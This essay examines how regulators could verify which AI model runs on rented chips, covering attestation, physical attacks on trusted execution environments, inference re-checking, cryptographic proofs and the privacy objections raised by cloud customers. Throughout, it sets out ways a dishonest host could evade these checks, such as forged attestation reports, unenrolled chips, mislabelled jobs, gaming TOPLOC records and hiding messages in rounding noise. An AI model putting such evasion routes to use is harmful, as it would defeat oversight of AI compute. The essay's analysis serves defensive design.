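In the late 1990s, long before cloud TEEs, IBM sold a small security processor, the 4758, that erased its keys if someone opened it, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. A server TEE has no tamper-detecting enclosure around its memory modules. To stop interposers, an enclosure would have to surround the CPU, the memory and the connections between them. Technicians regularly replace faulty memory, and each repair might then need a witness and a new seal.

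Shavit expected most physical attacks on a chip to leave damage that an inspector could find. The 2025 attacks weaken that expectation, because the interposer attaches to the memory module and leaves the processor intact. KU Leuven says that someone with access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

Surprise inspections would help only against attacks that keep the interposer in place. If extracting a key takes 15 minutes and the host needs to do it once a year, an inspector who arrives at a random moment has about a 1 in 35,000 chance of interrupting it. Afterwards the host can remove the interposer and keep using the key. Inspectors would do better to seal the servers before use and check the seals later, provided the host couldn't copy a seal or open a server without disturbing its seal.

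*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues) lists tamper resistance as an open challenge. It draws on an August 2024 workshop, held before any of the three attacks, and calls for protection against well-resourced attackers, perhaps including states. TEE.fail has since shown that attackers with far fewer resources can defeat current server TEEs.

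Baker and colleagues think security features inside AI chips could eventually give the most precise evidence of how the chips are used. For now, they see unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, and warn that insecure chips may need replacing. They expect that determined states could get around checks on the chip until research makes substantial progress.

Baker and colleagues also worry about untrusted suppliers. A chip can leave the factory with a hidden weakness, and a supplier's employee could leak keys without touching a server. The group proposes open designs for the security parts of AI chips so that many experts could examine them. Inspectors would also need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches the published design, which the group lists as a research problem. Chipmakers would then have to adopt the designs in their leading products.

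### Chips that check each other

Even a genuine report may come from the wrong machine. Intel's joint attestation service doesn't rule this out by itself, because it collects evidence from the CPU and the GPU independently.

It is difficult to tie an attestation report securely to an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on connections between customers and TEEs. An attacker can let a customer check a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

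Chips could instead check directly which other chips they are connected to. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between accelerators so a verifier could establish which chips form a cluster. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs already encrypt these links, though to protect data rather than enforce a license. A regulator could also record a server's CPU and GPUs when sealing it, then reject reports from any other combination.

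Checks between chips would make it much harder for a host to use a GPU report from another computer, but they would not stop a host that had extracted the key of the server's own CPU. That host would forge the CPU's report and present it with genuine reports from the GPUs. The checks therefore depend on the seals that protect the CPU's key.

### Chips outside the scheme

A dishonest host can avoid all this work by running the stolen model on chips that never report. Suppose it owns 1,000 GPUs and enrolls only 900. Every report from the 900 could be true while the other 100 run six copies of the stolen model, each using 16 GPUs. Older chips without attestation would be the easiest to use.

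If enrolled chips accepted data only from other enrolled chips, a host couldn't split a model across enrolled and unenrolled chips. O'Gara and colleagues also mention limiting how many accelerators can work together, to restrict large training runs. Neither measure would affect a cluster made entirely of unenrolled chips. A strict limit on cluster size would also hurt honest customers whose own models need many chips.

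The regulator therefore has to know which chips exist and what the enrolled ones are doing. Baker and colleagues similarly say that a verifier must confirm that declared uses follow the rules, then rule out undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centers.

For a known data center, the regulator could compare the chipmaker's delivery records with the list of chips that report. The host in the example would have to account for 100 missing GPUs. Some might be broken, switched off or sold, so an inspector would need to see them or check the paperwork. Delivery records wouldn't help with smuggled chips or a data center the regulator doesn't know about, but evidence from outside the chips, such as electricity use, might reveal them.

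### Work declared as something else

The renter can also lie about work on fully enrolled chips, for instance by passing off a stolen model as a physics simulation. In a data center with 100,000 chips, exempting even 5 percent for simulations would free 5,000 chips, enough to run 312 copies of a model that needs 16 chips per copy.

Rerunning part of the job exposes a renter who declares one program and runs another, because the results differ. But if a thief submits the stolen model's real code and data and labels the job a weather simulation, the rerun will match. The verifier therefore also has to examine what the program does, and a renter with a real simulation may have good reasons not to reveal its code.

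The host could keep exempt jobs on small, separate groups of chips with slow connections between them. A large language model split across those groups would run slowly, while many independent simulations would hardly be affected. But tightly linked simulations need fast connections as much as language models do, so their users would have to accept inspection of their code or use another host. The arrangement works only if the host is honest about how it has connected the chips.

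## Checks that do not rely on the chip's own word

A regulator who can't trust a chip's reports can look for evidence outside the chip. Suppose a renter claims to be serving a small public model, such as a version of Llama, on 16 GPUs but is actually running a stolen model. A public model is a good cover because anyone may use it. The regulator could recompute some of the renter's outputs, monitor the cluster's cables and power supply, or demand a mathematical proof of the computation.

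### Why an honest re-run can give different numbers

Anyone can download the public model and re-run a prompt to check an output, but the two outputs may not match, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100. It rounds the result to 100, adds another 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

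The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the type of GPU, the software, how many GPUs share the work and how many requests the server processes together (the batch size). The order usually has only a tiny effect on the result, but that can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and so change the rest of the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose the most likely token. A regulator who simply compared outputs would therefore accuse some honest hosts, as *Hawkeye* (2026) points out.

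### Re-running with a tolerance

The regulator can check a response by feeding the prompt and the claimed response into the model together, so the GPU processes all the tokens in parallel instead of generating them again one by one. Karvonen and colleagues put the speed advantage at three to five times. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of untrusted computers, reports checks up to 100 times faster than the original generation.

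That project used TOPLOC, a method that compares numbers inside the model. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) found in *TOPLOC* that rounding affects large internal values less than small ones. For every 32 tokens, the host's software therefore takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer and packs them into a 258-byte record. The verifier recomputes the values and counts how many have a different exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size. It rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining differences are too large.

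Honest runs on different GPUs and software never had more than 28 mismatches. Changing the prompt caused at least 67, and using a different model caused at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues expect slightly fine-tuned models to be much harder to detect.

A thief can get around TOPLOC by generating a response with the stolen model, then running the public model over the finished text once to produce a valid record. This works because the record doesn't show that the public model generated the text, only that it processed it.

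Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, closes this gap by checking how the host chose each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same noise, so a verifier with the seed can repeat the choice. For each token, the verifier computes

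δ = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_h + T·g_h),

where ℓ is a token's score, *g* its noise and *T* the temperature, which sets how strongly the noise counts. The letter *v* marks the verifier's choice and *h* the host's. If they chose the same token, δ is zero. If rounding tipped a close decision, δ is small. A different model will often choose tokens that the declared model ranks far lower, which makes δ large. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest machines.

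In honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. With false alarms held to 1 percent, Token-DiFR almost perfectly detected models rounded to 4 bits per weight, using about 300 tokens. A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values and needed only two tokens, but it has the same weakness as TOPLOC. For one model, when the honest runs came from several types of GPU, Token-DiFR had trouble detecting a small change in sampling temperature but still caught the 4-bit version. Swapping in an unrelated stolen model should be easier to detect than any of these changes.

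Newer work removes the need for a tolerance in many cases. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that a verifier can exactly reproduce the results of common inference software if it knows the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions, how the GPUs divided the work and the batch size at each step. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed models in which parallel calculations update the same number in no fixed order. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary CPU. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it matched all 71 million internal values compared in one part of the network. With such a tool, a verifier could check each output for an exact match without owning the same GPUs as the host.

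### How many outputs to check

Suppose the renter submits records of *n* outputs, *m* of them false, and the regulator checks a random fraction *p*. The sample misses each false output with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of catching at least one is approximately 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. The table shows the result for a million outputs and 1,000 checks (*p* = 0.001).

| False outputs in a million | Chance of catching at least one |
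|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

If the test detects a false output only with probability *d*, then *pd* replaces *p* in the formula. For a given share of false outputs, the result depends on the number of checks and barely on *n*, so a larger service doesn't need more checks. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching a host that misreports one output in 1,000. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the daily arithmetic would occupy about three server CPUs. Imitating a GPU's rounding would require at least ten times as many, which is still a modest number.

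These calculations cover only the outputs that the renter submits, so the renter could leave out everything the stolen model generated. If the regulator expects more records, the renter could invent prompts, run the public model on them and submit the results, and every check would pass. The regulator therefore needs independent evidence of what went in and out of the cluster.

### Monitoring the cables and the power supply

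A network tap copies the data that pass through a cable. Baker and colleagues propose placing taps between AI chips and using software to compare the traffic with the declared work. Hosts could add some versions to existing data centers, though the strongest would need new hardware next to the chips. Researchers do not yet know how to show from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work.

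A simpler arrangement puts the taps on the cables that connect a group of chips to the outside world:

1. The tap hashes all the data that enter or leave, and sends the regulator only the hashes.
2. The host stores the data.
3. The regulator later picks random stretches of traffic, and the host has to produce data that match the hashes.
4. A guarded machine inside the data center re-runs the declared model on the prompts and compares the results with the recorded responses.

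The renter can no longer submit invented records, because they would not match the hashes of the data that passed through the cable. The stolen model's answers are useful only if they leave the cluster, so they end up in the data that the regulator samples from.

However, users' connections to a chat service are normally encrypted, so the tap's recordings would be unreadable unless the renter supplied the keys. That raises the question of what a verifier may learn about customers. Cankaya also warns that a server can hide messages inside traffic that looks legitimate, for example in variations that a verifier would attribute to rounding. Exact re-runs would expose those variations. A dishonest host could also bypass the tap with a second cable or a radio link, so the regulator would have to inspect the surroundings too.

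Power sensors give cruder evidence, because they show how hard the chips are working but not which model they run. Baker and colleagues would have physically secured chips re-run part of the declared work to confirm it. The verifier would then use power readings to estimate how much work the cluster did in total, and compare that with the declared total. To make that estimate possible, researchers still have to work out how efficiently a given cluster can run a given job and how much power it should draw.

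Monitoring would require taps, sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and a small trusted cluster for the analysis. Baker and colleagues caution that many of these technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attacks.

### Mathematical proofs of the computation

With a cryptographic proof, the regulator can check an output without having the weights or re-running the model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main steps:

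1. The host publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights so that nobody can change them later.
2. It runs the model in whole-number arithmetic and keeps every intermediate result.
3. It expresses the run as equations that connect the prompt, the weights, the intermediate results and the output. For operations that are awkward to write as equations, it shows that each input and output appears together in a fixed table.
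4. The verifier sends random challenges. A host whose equations don't hold has almost no chance of answering them all correctly.
5. The host shows that its answers agree with the commitment.

A method called sumcheck makes the fourth step manageable. Multiplying matrices means adding up many products, and sumcheck verifies a sum of 2^*n* terms in *n* short rounds. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

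The regulator needs only the commitment, the prompt, the output and the proof. It doesn't have to trust the host, the chipmaker or any hardware in the data center. But producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. Xia and colleagues measured zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. With 2,048 tokens, proving one of the model's 32 layers took 48 seconds, 249 times as long as running it.

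Newer systems are faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's work on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds with one GPU. Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents for a request of that length. Anthropic's FlashProve handles the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Its proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to process the same text, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026).

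Proving every output would still take dozens of times more computing than running the service. At Solberg's ratio, proving one request in 1,000 would add about 4 to 5 percent to the computing. For a million requests of 4,096 tokens, the thousand proofs would cost $64. The host would have to commit to all its outputs before learning which ones to prove.

Researchers have also tried proving only parts of a run. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a test on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, in which the host commits to 163 chunks of the computation and proves five. Those two steps took 21 minutes, but running the model in whole numbers beforehand took 13.5 hours. Five chunks are enough to expose a host that ran a different model throughout, but if only one chunk is false, the chance of catching it is 3 percent. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026)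 reports a method that committed to a whole run of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove the same model. The faster method gives up part of the cryptographic guarantee and assumes that the internal values of different models are easy to tell apart.

### Why fixed weights help

A model's weights stay the same from one request to the next, so the host can commit to them once and use the commitment in every proof. Xia and colleagues measured how much time this saves when fine-tuning a small adapter on a fixed 7-billion-parameter model. Linking the proof to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048, so the time per token fell from 0.18 seconds to less than 0.006. The time for the same step on the intermediate results grew from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds, because longer texts produce more of them.

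Fixed weights would also simplify licensing, because an authority could list a model's commitment once and every later proof would refer to that entry. As with hashes, each altered version would need its own entry.

Owners of secret models would have to choose the proof system carefully. Solberg's proofs are not designed to hide the weights, and about 20,000 of them would be enough to leak a secret model. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token of the response.

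Both systems prove the computations of a whole-number version of the model, which behaves slightly differently from the original. In Solberg's test, the two versions chose the same most likely token 86 percent of the time. A host would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, or its proofs wouldn't match the answers they received. Song's own design accepts ordinary floating-point arithmetic, but with its default settings, a host could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass.

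### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

None of these proofs ties a computation to a particular chip. Song writes that the statement is "about possession of a compliant trace, not about which GPU executed what". The renter could run the public model on a few cheap GPUs elsewhere, prove all of its outputs and use the 16 rented GPUs for the stolen model. Re-running outputs has the same limitation. Even if the renter runs the public model on the rented GPUs, they could run a stolen model there too.

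To rule this out, the regulator has to account for all the computing that the 16 GPUs could have done. Suppose they can generate at most 100 million tokens a day with the declared model, and the renter can show that they generated 60 million. The other 40 percent of their time, or 9.6 hours a day, is unexplained. The GPUs may have been idle because the renter had few customers at night, but they could also have been running a stolen model during those hours.

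A thief would do best to declare a small model, which produces convincing outputs with little computing. The regulator therefore has to work out how much computing the declared outputs needed, not just count them. Xia and colleagues note that someone could also declare a large model with weights chosen so that the calculation reduces to that of a much smaller one. The proof would be valid, but most of the computing it seems to represent would never have taken place. This trick would be harder to use if licenses covered only weights that an authority had examined.

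Several kinds of evidence could narrow the gap:

- Power readings would show whether the GPUs were idle during the unexplained hours.
- Exact re-runs can reveal the batch size, because it affects the rounding. The regulator could then estimate how long the declared work should have taken. This wouldn't work with software that gives the same results for every batch size, which Cankaya notes is already in use.
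- The regulator could fill the GPUs' spare memory with random data and ask for random pieces at short notice. A stolen model of one terabyte would take up 62.5 of the 80 gigabytes on each of 16 GPUs, so the renter would have to delete some of the random data to make room. Slow answers would suggest that the data were elsewhere.

Small errors matter much more in a large data center than in a single rental. If the accounts are accurate to within 2 percent, a renter with 16 GPUs can hide about half an hour of use a day. In a data center with 100,000 GPUs, 2 percent is 2,000 GPUs, enough to run 125 copies of the stolen model at 16 GPUs each. A separate meter on each server would make it harder to hide a few busy GPUs among thousands, but a dishonest host could still move the stolen model between groups of GPUs and stay within the margin of error on each.

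An honest host could do this accounting from its usage records and power meters. If the host is dishonest, the regulator needs its own sealed instruments and a reliable list of the chips in the building. Employees might also report hidden machines. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews much closer to ready than taps or sensors, but say that the success of these methods depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A secret group of 16 GPUs might need only two or three accomplices.

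## Privacy objections of cloud customers and the replies

Customers running models legally would have to pass the same checks as those running stolen ones. A hospital in Nairobi, for example, might fine-tune a large public language model on its doctors' letters and run it on 16 GPUs rented in Dubai, and an American regulator might want evidence that the model isn't stolen. The hospital has nothing to hide about where the model came from, but it has a duty to protect its patients' records, and it may not want a foreign government to know what it runs.

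### What the hospital would disclose

How much the hospital gives away depends on the kind of check.

| Check | What it could reveal | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Nothing about the contents, but the same value appears wherever the model runs | The verifier |
| Fingerprint | The model's ancestry, and perhaps samples of its weights and its number of layers | The registry |
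| Comparison of complete weights | The whole model, including its architecture | Whoever runs the comparison |
| GPU attestation | Which GPUs the hospital uses and when they report | The verifier, and the chipmaker if it runs the checking service |
| Usage records and power readings | When and how heavily the hospital uses the GPUs | The host and the regulator |
| Re-running outputs | Prompts and answers, which may name patients | Whoever re-runs them |

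Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann (2026) point out in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, a draft submitted to the IETF, that hashes of customized software can quickly become unique identifiers. If a hospital fine-tunes a model that nobody else runs, the hash of the weights identifies the hospital. If the same hash turns up in Dubai in March and in Frankfurt in June, the verifier knows that the hospital has changed hosts. Further fine-tuning would change the hash, but the GPUs provide a second link because each NVIDIA GPU has a certificate that uniquely identifies it, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing.

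Some designs also attest the model's inputs. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the signed evidence contains only a hash of each private input. The hash hides a long document well, but not a short, predictable question. If a hospital has 50,000 patients and a doctor asks whether one of them has HIV, anyone with the patient list can hash every version of the question in under a second and see which one matches. The hospital can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each input before hashing it.

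Privacy depends on who receives the evidence as well as what it contains. Ounsworth and colleagues distinguish the verifier, which needs detailed evidence, from the party that acts on the result, which often needs only a yes or no. A private company could verify the hospital's server and tell the regulator only that the license is valid until Friday. If the host in Dubai passes the evidence along, the hospital's server can encrypt it so that only the verifier can read it. The verifier could still keep what it reads, so Ounsworth and colleagues also call for audits and limits on how long it may store the data.

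The hospital has its own reason to want attestation, which can confirm that confidential computing is hiding patients' data from the host. To get this protection, it has to rent machines that support it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI in use, examined four vendors' model APIs and found that none offered NVIDIA's version of confidential computing.

### What customers might object to

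Nobody yet requires renters to attest their weights, so the published objections come mostly from disputes about other kinds of attestation and chip control.

Trade secrets are the most obvious concern. A fine-tuned model may have taken years of data collection, and a regulator's staff could leak it or a foreign intelligence service could steal it. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation, and concentrate information and power. A hospital's weights are also sensitive because language models sometimes memorize passages from their training data, so handing over the weights might expose parts of patients' letters.

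That could break the hospital's duty of confidentiality even if the regulator never looked for patients' names. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, raised a similar concern when Intel asked for comments on an early attestation technology. Schoen (2003) warned in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* that such technology could disclose personal data, and that companies could abuse it even if it was optional.

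A foreign government might also ask for more information over time. Ounsworth and colleagues describe "coercive uses" of attestation, in which a verifier extracts information the other side would not otherwise give. The American regulator might start with a hash and later demand a fingerprint, then samples of the training data. If the hospital refused, it would lose its chips. Kenya's government might also object to an American agency deciding which models a Kenyan hospital may use.

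### NVIDIA and China's questions about the H20

The power to cut off customers caused a public dispute in the summer of 2025. The Trump administration allowed NVIDIA to resume selling the H20, a less advanced AI chip, to China. About two weeks later, on July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip. In a statement quoted by TRT World, the agency said that US lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, which the proposed Chip Security Act would require. It also said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

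NVIDIA told the Associated Press, in a statement carried by CTV News, that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. But Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by August 12, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work. Security may not have been the only motive, since China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

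NVIDIA made a broader argument in early August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. The post opposes any built-in control that could disable GPUs without the user's knowledge and consent. Reber compares such a control to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the built-in access damaged trust in the systems that used it.

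The Chinese agency objected to tracking and remote shutdown, not weight attestation, and NVIDIA's post doesn't mention checking which model a chip runs. NVIDIA sells attestation, and Reber supports monitoring software that customers knowingly accept. Letting a hospital choose to prove what it runs would fit that principle. A chip that blocked unlicensed weights would come much closer to what Reber condemns, because the hospital couldn't switch the check off.

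Unlike Clipper, which gave the government a way to read private messages, a license check wouldn't by itself give anyone the hospital's data. But Reber's warning about a single point of failure applies to both. An attacker who stole the licensing authority's signing key could approve any stolen model, and one who took over its servers could stop renewals for every hospital at once. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would make both kinds of abuse harder.

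### The trusted computing dispute

People argued about most of these issues two decades earlier, when Microsoft, Intel and other companies planned to build attestation into personal computers. The companies called this trusted computing and said it would protect users from viruses and intruders.

Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, accepted that trusted computing could improve security but objected to remote attestation. At the time, a website couldn't reliably tell what software a visitor was using. Some banks required Microsoft's browser, and people with other browsers got in by having their software identify itself as Microsoft's. Schoen wanted to keep this uncertainty, which attestation would remove, because a company that can't tell what software you run can't force you to run something else. The companies developing trusted computing replied that nobody had to provide an attestation,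 but Schoen thought that wouldn't help much if banks and other important services refused to deal with anyone who declined.

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, worried more about the power of whoever controlled the system. In *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) predicted that companies would use blacklists against pirated music and software, and that courts and governments would then extend them to other material. He imagined a future American president with one button that launches missiles and another that "turns off all the PCs in China", and asked which one the Chinese would fear more.

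Anyone may modify Linux, a free operating system, but Anderson expected that a modified version would need a new certificate before it could work with trusted computing services. That would make the freedom to change the code much less useful. The hospital would be in a very similar position under an allowlist. It could legally download and fine-tune a public model, but could not run the result on rented chips until somebody approved it.

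Schoen proposed a remedy called Owner Override, which would let a computer's owner, when physically present, make it produce a false attestation. A virus couldn't do this, so attestation would still expose tampering the owner didn't know about, but outsiders couldn't use attestation to control the owner. Schoen reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies resisted the idea.

The objection also applies to the cloud, but Owner Override would not resolve it there. It would make a license check useless, because a dishonest host could falsely report that it was running a licensed model. It would hardly help the hospital either, because the host owns the rented server and would therefore hold the override. The host could then falsely tell the hospital that its patients' data were in a TEE. Schoen acknowledged that the proposal would prevent people from sending data to someone else's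 computer while controlling how it was used, which is what cloud customers now buy confidential computing to do.

The argument returned in 2023, after a proposal to let websites ask browsers for attestation. The Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's design, objected, arguing that open services should at most ask for specific properties, such as whether a human is involved, and should avoid asking which software someone uses (IAB, 2023). It accepted attestation for services with intentionally restricted access, and a regulator could say that rented AI chips are such a service. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, asked for changes to the board's statement in its *Response to the Internet Architecture Board's Statement on Attestation* (2023), arguing that particular policies cause harm, not attestation itself.

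The hospital's case partly supports the industry's point. The hospital can use the signed report to confirm that its host isn't spying on it, but a regulator can use the same report to see what the hospital runs. Checking only for stolen models would do less harm than requiring models to be on an approved list. But a government can change the rule after the hardware is in place. Anderson expected the blacklists to spread this way.

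### Comparing models without showing them

Several techniques could reduce what the hospital discloses. The most sensitive step is the comparison with protected models, because some of the best fingerprint tests need complete weights. A registry could run the comparison inside a TEE:

1. The registry publishes the comparison program. The hospital and the developers of the protected models inspect it and compute the measurement it should have.
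2. The registry starts the program in a TEE, and both sides check its attestation before sending anything.
3. The hospital sends its encrypted weights, and the developers send encrypted fingerprints or weights. Only the program in the TEE receives the keys.
4. The program reports whether there is a match and erases its copies.

The registry learns the answer without seeing either model. Similarly, a guarded machine could re-run a sample of the hospital's prompts and show the regulator only whether the answers matched.

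Each result still reveals some information. A thief could submit disguised copies until one passed, so the registry would have to limit how often each applicant may try. The hospital also has to trust the chipmaker, the experts who reviewed the program and the company that hosts the machine. Because of physical attacks such as TEE.fail, *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) recommends a host with no reason to attack either side, such as a large cloud company. A machine in the American regulator's building would not meet that standard.

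### Proving a property of the model

Imamura's design uses a reusable certificate to connect the registry's answer to the model the hospital later runs in Dubai. An audit program in a TEE hashes the private file and tests it. The hardware then signs a statement containing the hash, the test settings and the result. When the hospital's serving program in Dubai reports the same hash, the regulator knows that this model passed the test, without ever having received it. The hospital has to repeat the test only if it changes the model or the chipmaker withdraws trust from the TEE that signed the certificate.

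An applicant could run many tests and show only the favorable results, so the regulator would have to specify the test and its settings in advance. The regulator would also have to trust the audit program, because a flawed program would produce a genuine certificate for a wrong result.

Imamura's prototype uses Intel SGX to check small Python programs for security problems. The paper only sketches a version for model weights, and its example is a score on a security benchmark. A test for stolen weights would be a further step, and it would have the error rates of whichever fingerprint it used.

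### Hiding which licensed model is running

The certificate still contains the weight hash, which identifies the hospital. To hide it, the hospital could prove that its model is on the allowlist without showing which entry it is. Ounsworth and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs for this kind of question. Such a proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. One possible design uses the Merkle trees described earlier:

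1. The authority arranges the hashes of all licensed models in a Merkle tree and publishes the final hash.
2. The hospital's serving program hashes its weights, and the hardware signs the result together with the regulator's nonce. This signed report stays with the hospital.
3. The hospital's software produces a proof that it has a genuine report with this nonce, and that the weight hash in the report belongs to the tree.
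4. The regulator checks the proof against the nonce and the published final hash.

In a tree of about a million models (2^20), each entry is 20 steps from the final hash. The proof therefore has to cover about 20 hash calculations and some signature checks, which should take far less computation than proving the billions of operations needed to run the model. But Ounsworth and colleagues, whose draft covers attestation in general rather than AI models, caution that zero-knowledge proofs add complexity and may be slow.

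The regulator would still see when a proof arrived, from which network address and for which version of the list. If the list for Kenyan hospitals had only five entries, the proof would hide very little. A dishonest authority could give the hospital a different list from everyone else's, so the hospital would need to confirm that everyone had received the same final hash. The hospital would also have to trust the proof-generating software not to leak the report.

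The regulator would lose some information it might want. It could still withdraw a license by removing a model's entry, which would make that model's next proof fail. But if someone stole the hospital's licensed model and ran an exact copy, the regulator couldn't tell the thief's proofs from the hospital's unless each entry also named the approved customer or chips and each proof covered them as well as the model.

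### Hiding which chip is reporting

Even if the hospital hides its model, its GPUs and CPUs can still identify it through their certificates. In anonymous attestation, a chip proves that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without showing which one it is. Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture*, describe how the best-known version works:

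1. The chip proves its identity once to an issuer, using evidence from its manufacturer.
2. The issuer gives it a credential. All chips in the group get their credentials from the same issuer key.
3. For each report, the chip mixes fresh random numbers into the credential, so that no two reports look related.
4. The verifier checks the report with the group's public key. Even if the issuer and the verifier work together, they can't tell which chip signed it.

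The group has to be large, and the rest of the attestation report must not single out the chip. Suppose the hospital's GPUs belong to a group of 20,000, but only 40 GPUs in the group, including the hospital's, run an old driver version. A report that includes the driver version narrows the group to those 40. If the report also contains the hospital's weight hash, the hospital is no longer anonymous. The hospital would need to hide both its model and its chips, and it would have to trust the issuer not to create a separate group for each customer.

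Anonymity conflicts with one of the defenses against forged reports, the register. If a host used one stolen key on 100 servers, the register would expose one server apparently running 800 GPUs, but if all reports were anonymous, they would look unrelated. Birkholz and colleagues agree that anonymity makes keys difficult to revoke. In one solution, from Intel, each chip also proves that it didn't sign any report on a revocation list. The regulator can then block a cheating chip without learning which one it is, but only after recognizing one of its reports as false.

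Short-lived pseudonyms might be a workable compromise, and Ounsworth and colleagues prefer them to permanent identifiers. If each chip kept one pseudonym for a day, the regulator could notice a pseudonym that appeared on 800 GPUs but could not track the hospital from one day to the next. A thief who used each stolen key on only a few servers might still escape notice.

An older approach relies on a trusted third party, called a privacy certificate authority, that checks a device's real identity and vouches for it to others, so the authority knows the identity of every device it vouches for. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) adds that the whole system depends on this one organization, which could also become a bottleneck.

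Software for anonymous attestation already works on the security chips in ordinary computers. The draft standard for it expired in September 2026, according to the IETF's site. Each NVIDIA GPU attests with its own identity, so NVIDIA would have to add support for group credentials, or an intermediary would have to check the GPUs and pass on only the result.

### Whether verification could widen access

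Some researchers think that attestation could give customers more freedom than they have now. In an essay for the American think tank IFP, Ammann and Dalrymple (2025) argue that governments must currently choose between restricting AI and accepting the risk of misuse, because they can't check how people use it without intrusive surveillance. If customers could use chips to prove that they were following the rules without revealing anything else, governments could allow exports more broadly. They compare this with the odometer in a used car. Buyers were wary until sellers could prove how far a car had traveled, and the proof helped honest sellers most.

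Baker and colleagues make a similar point about US export controls, which block harmless uses along with military ones in more than a dozen countries. Verifying how chips are used could replace some of these country-wide bans. If export rules kept advanced chips out of the countries where the hospital could rent them, it might gladly accept attestation in return for access, but if it can already rent the chips freely, a license check only adds work and risk.

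The argument also assumes better hardware than anyone sells today, like flexHEG. Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year public research program, costing about $30 million, to build a working prototype and leave the finished product to industry. They consider purely cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. Newer proof systems are faster but still require far too much computation to use on every request. On current hardware, the hospital would rely on TEEs that a determined host can break.

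A simpler protection would be to exempt small customers. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to very large users of AI chips, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else. Such a limit would exclude the hospital's 16 GPUs, but it would also exclude a thief running stolen weights on that many GPUs.

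## What export law requires and who would issue licenses

US export law already exempts small customers in a similar way. Since November 19, 2026, a data center anywhere in the world may need an American license before it rents large amounts of advanced computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Whether it needs one depends on who the customer is and how much computing power the customer gets. A license for weights would be a new kind of license because it would depend on which model the customer runs.

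### From exported chips to rented ones

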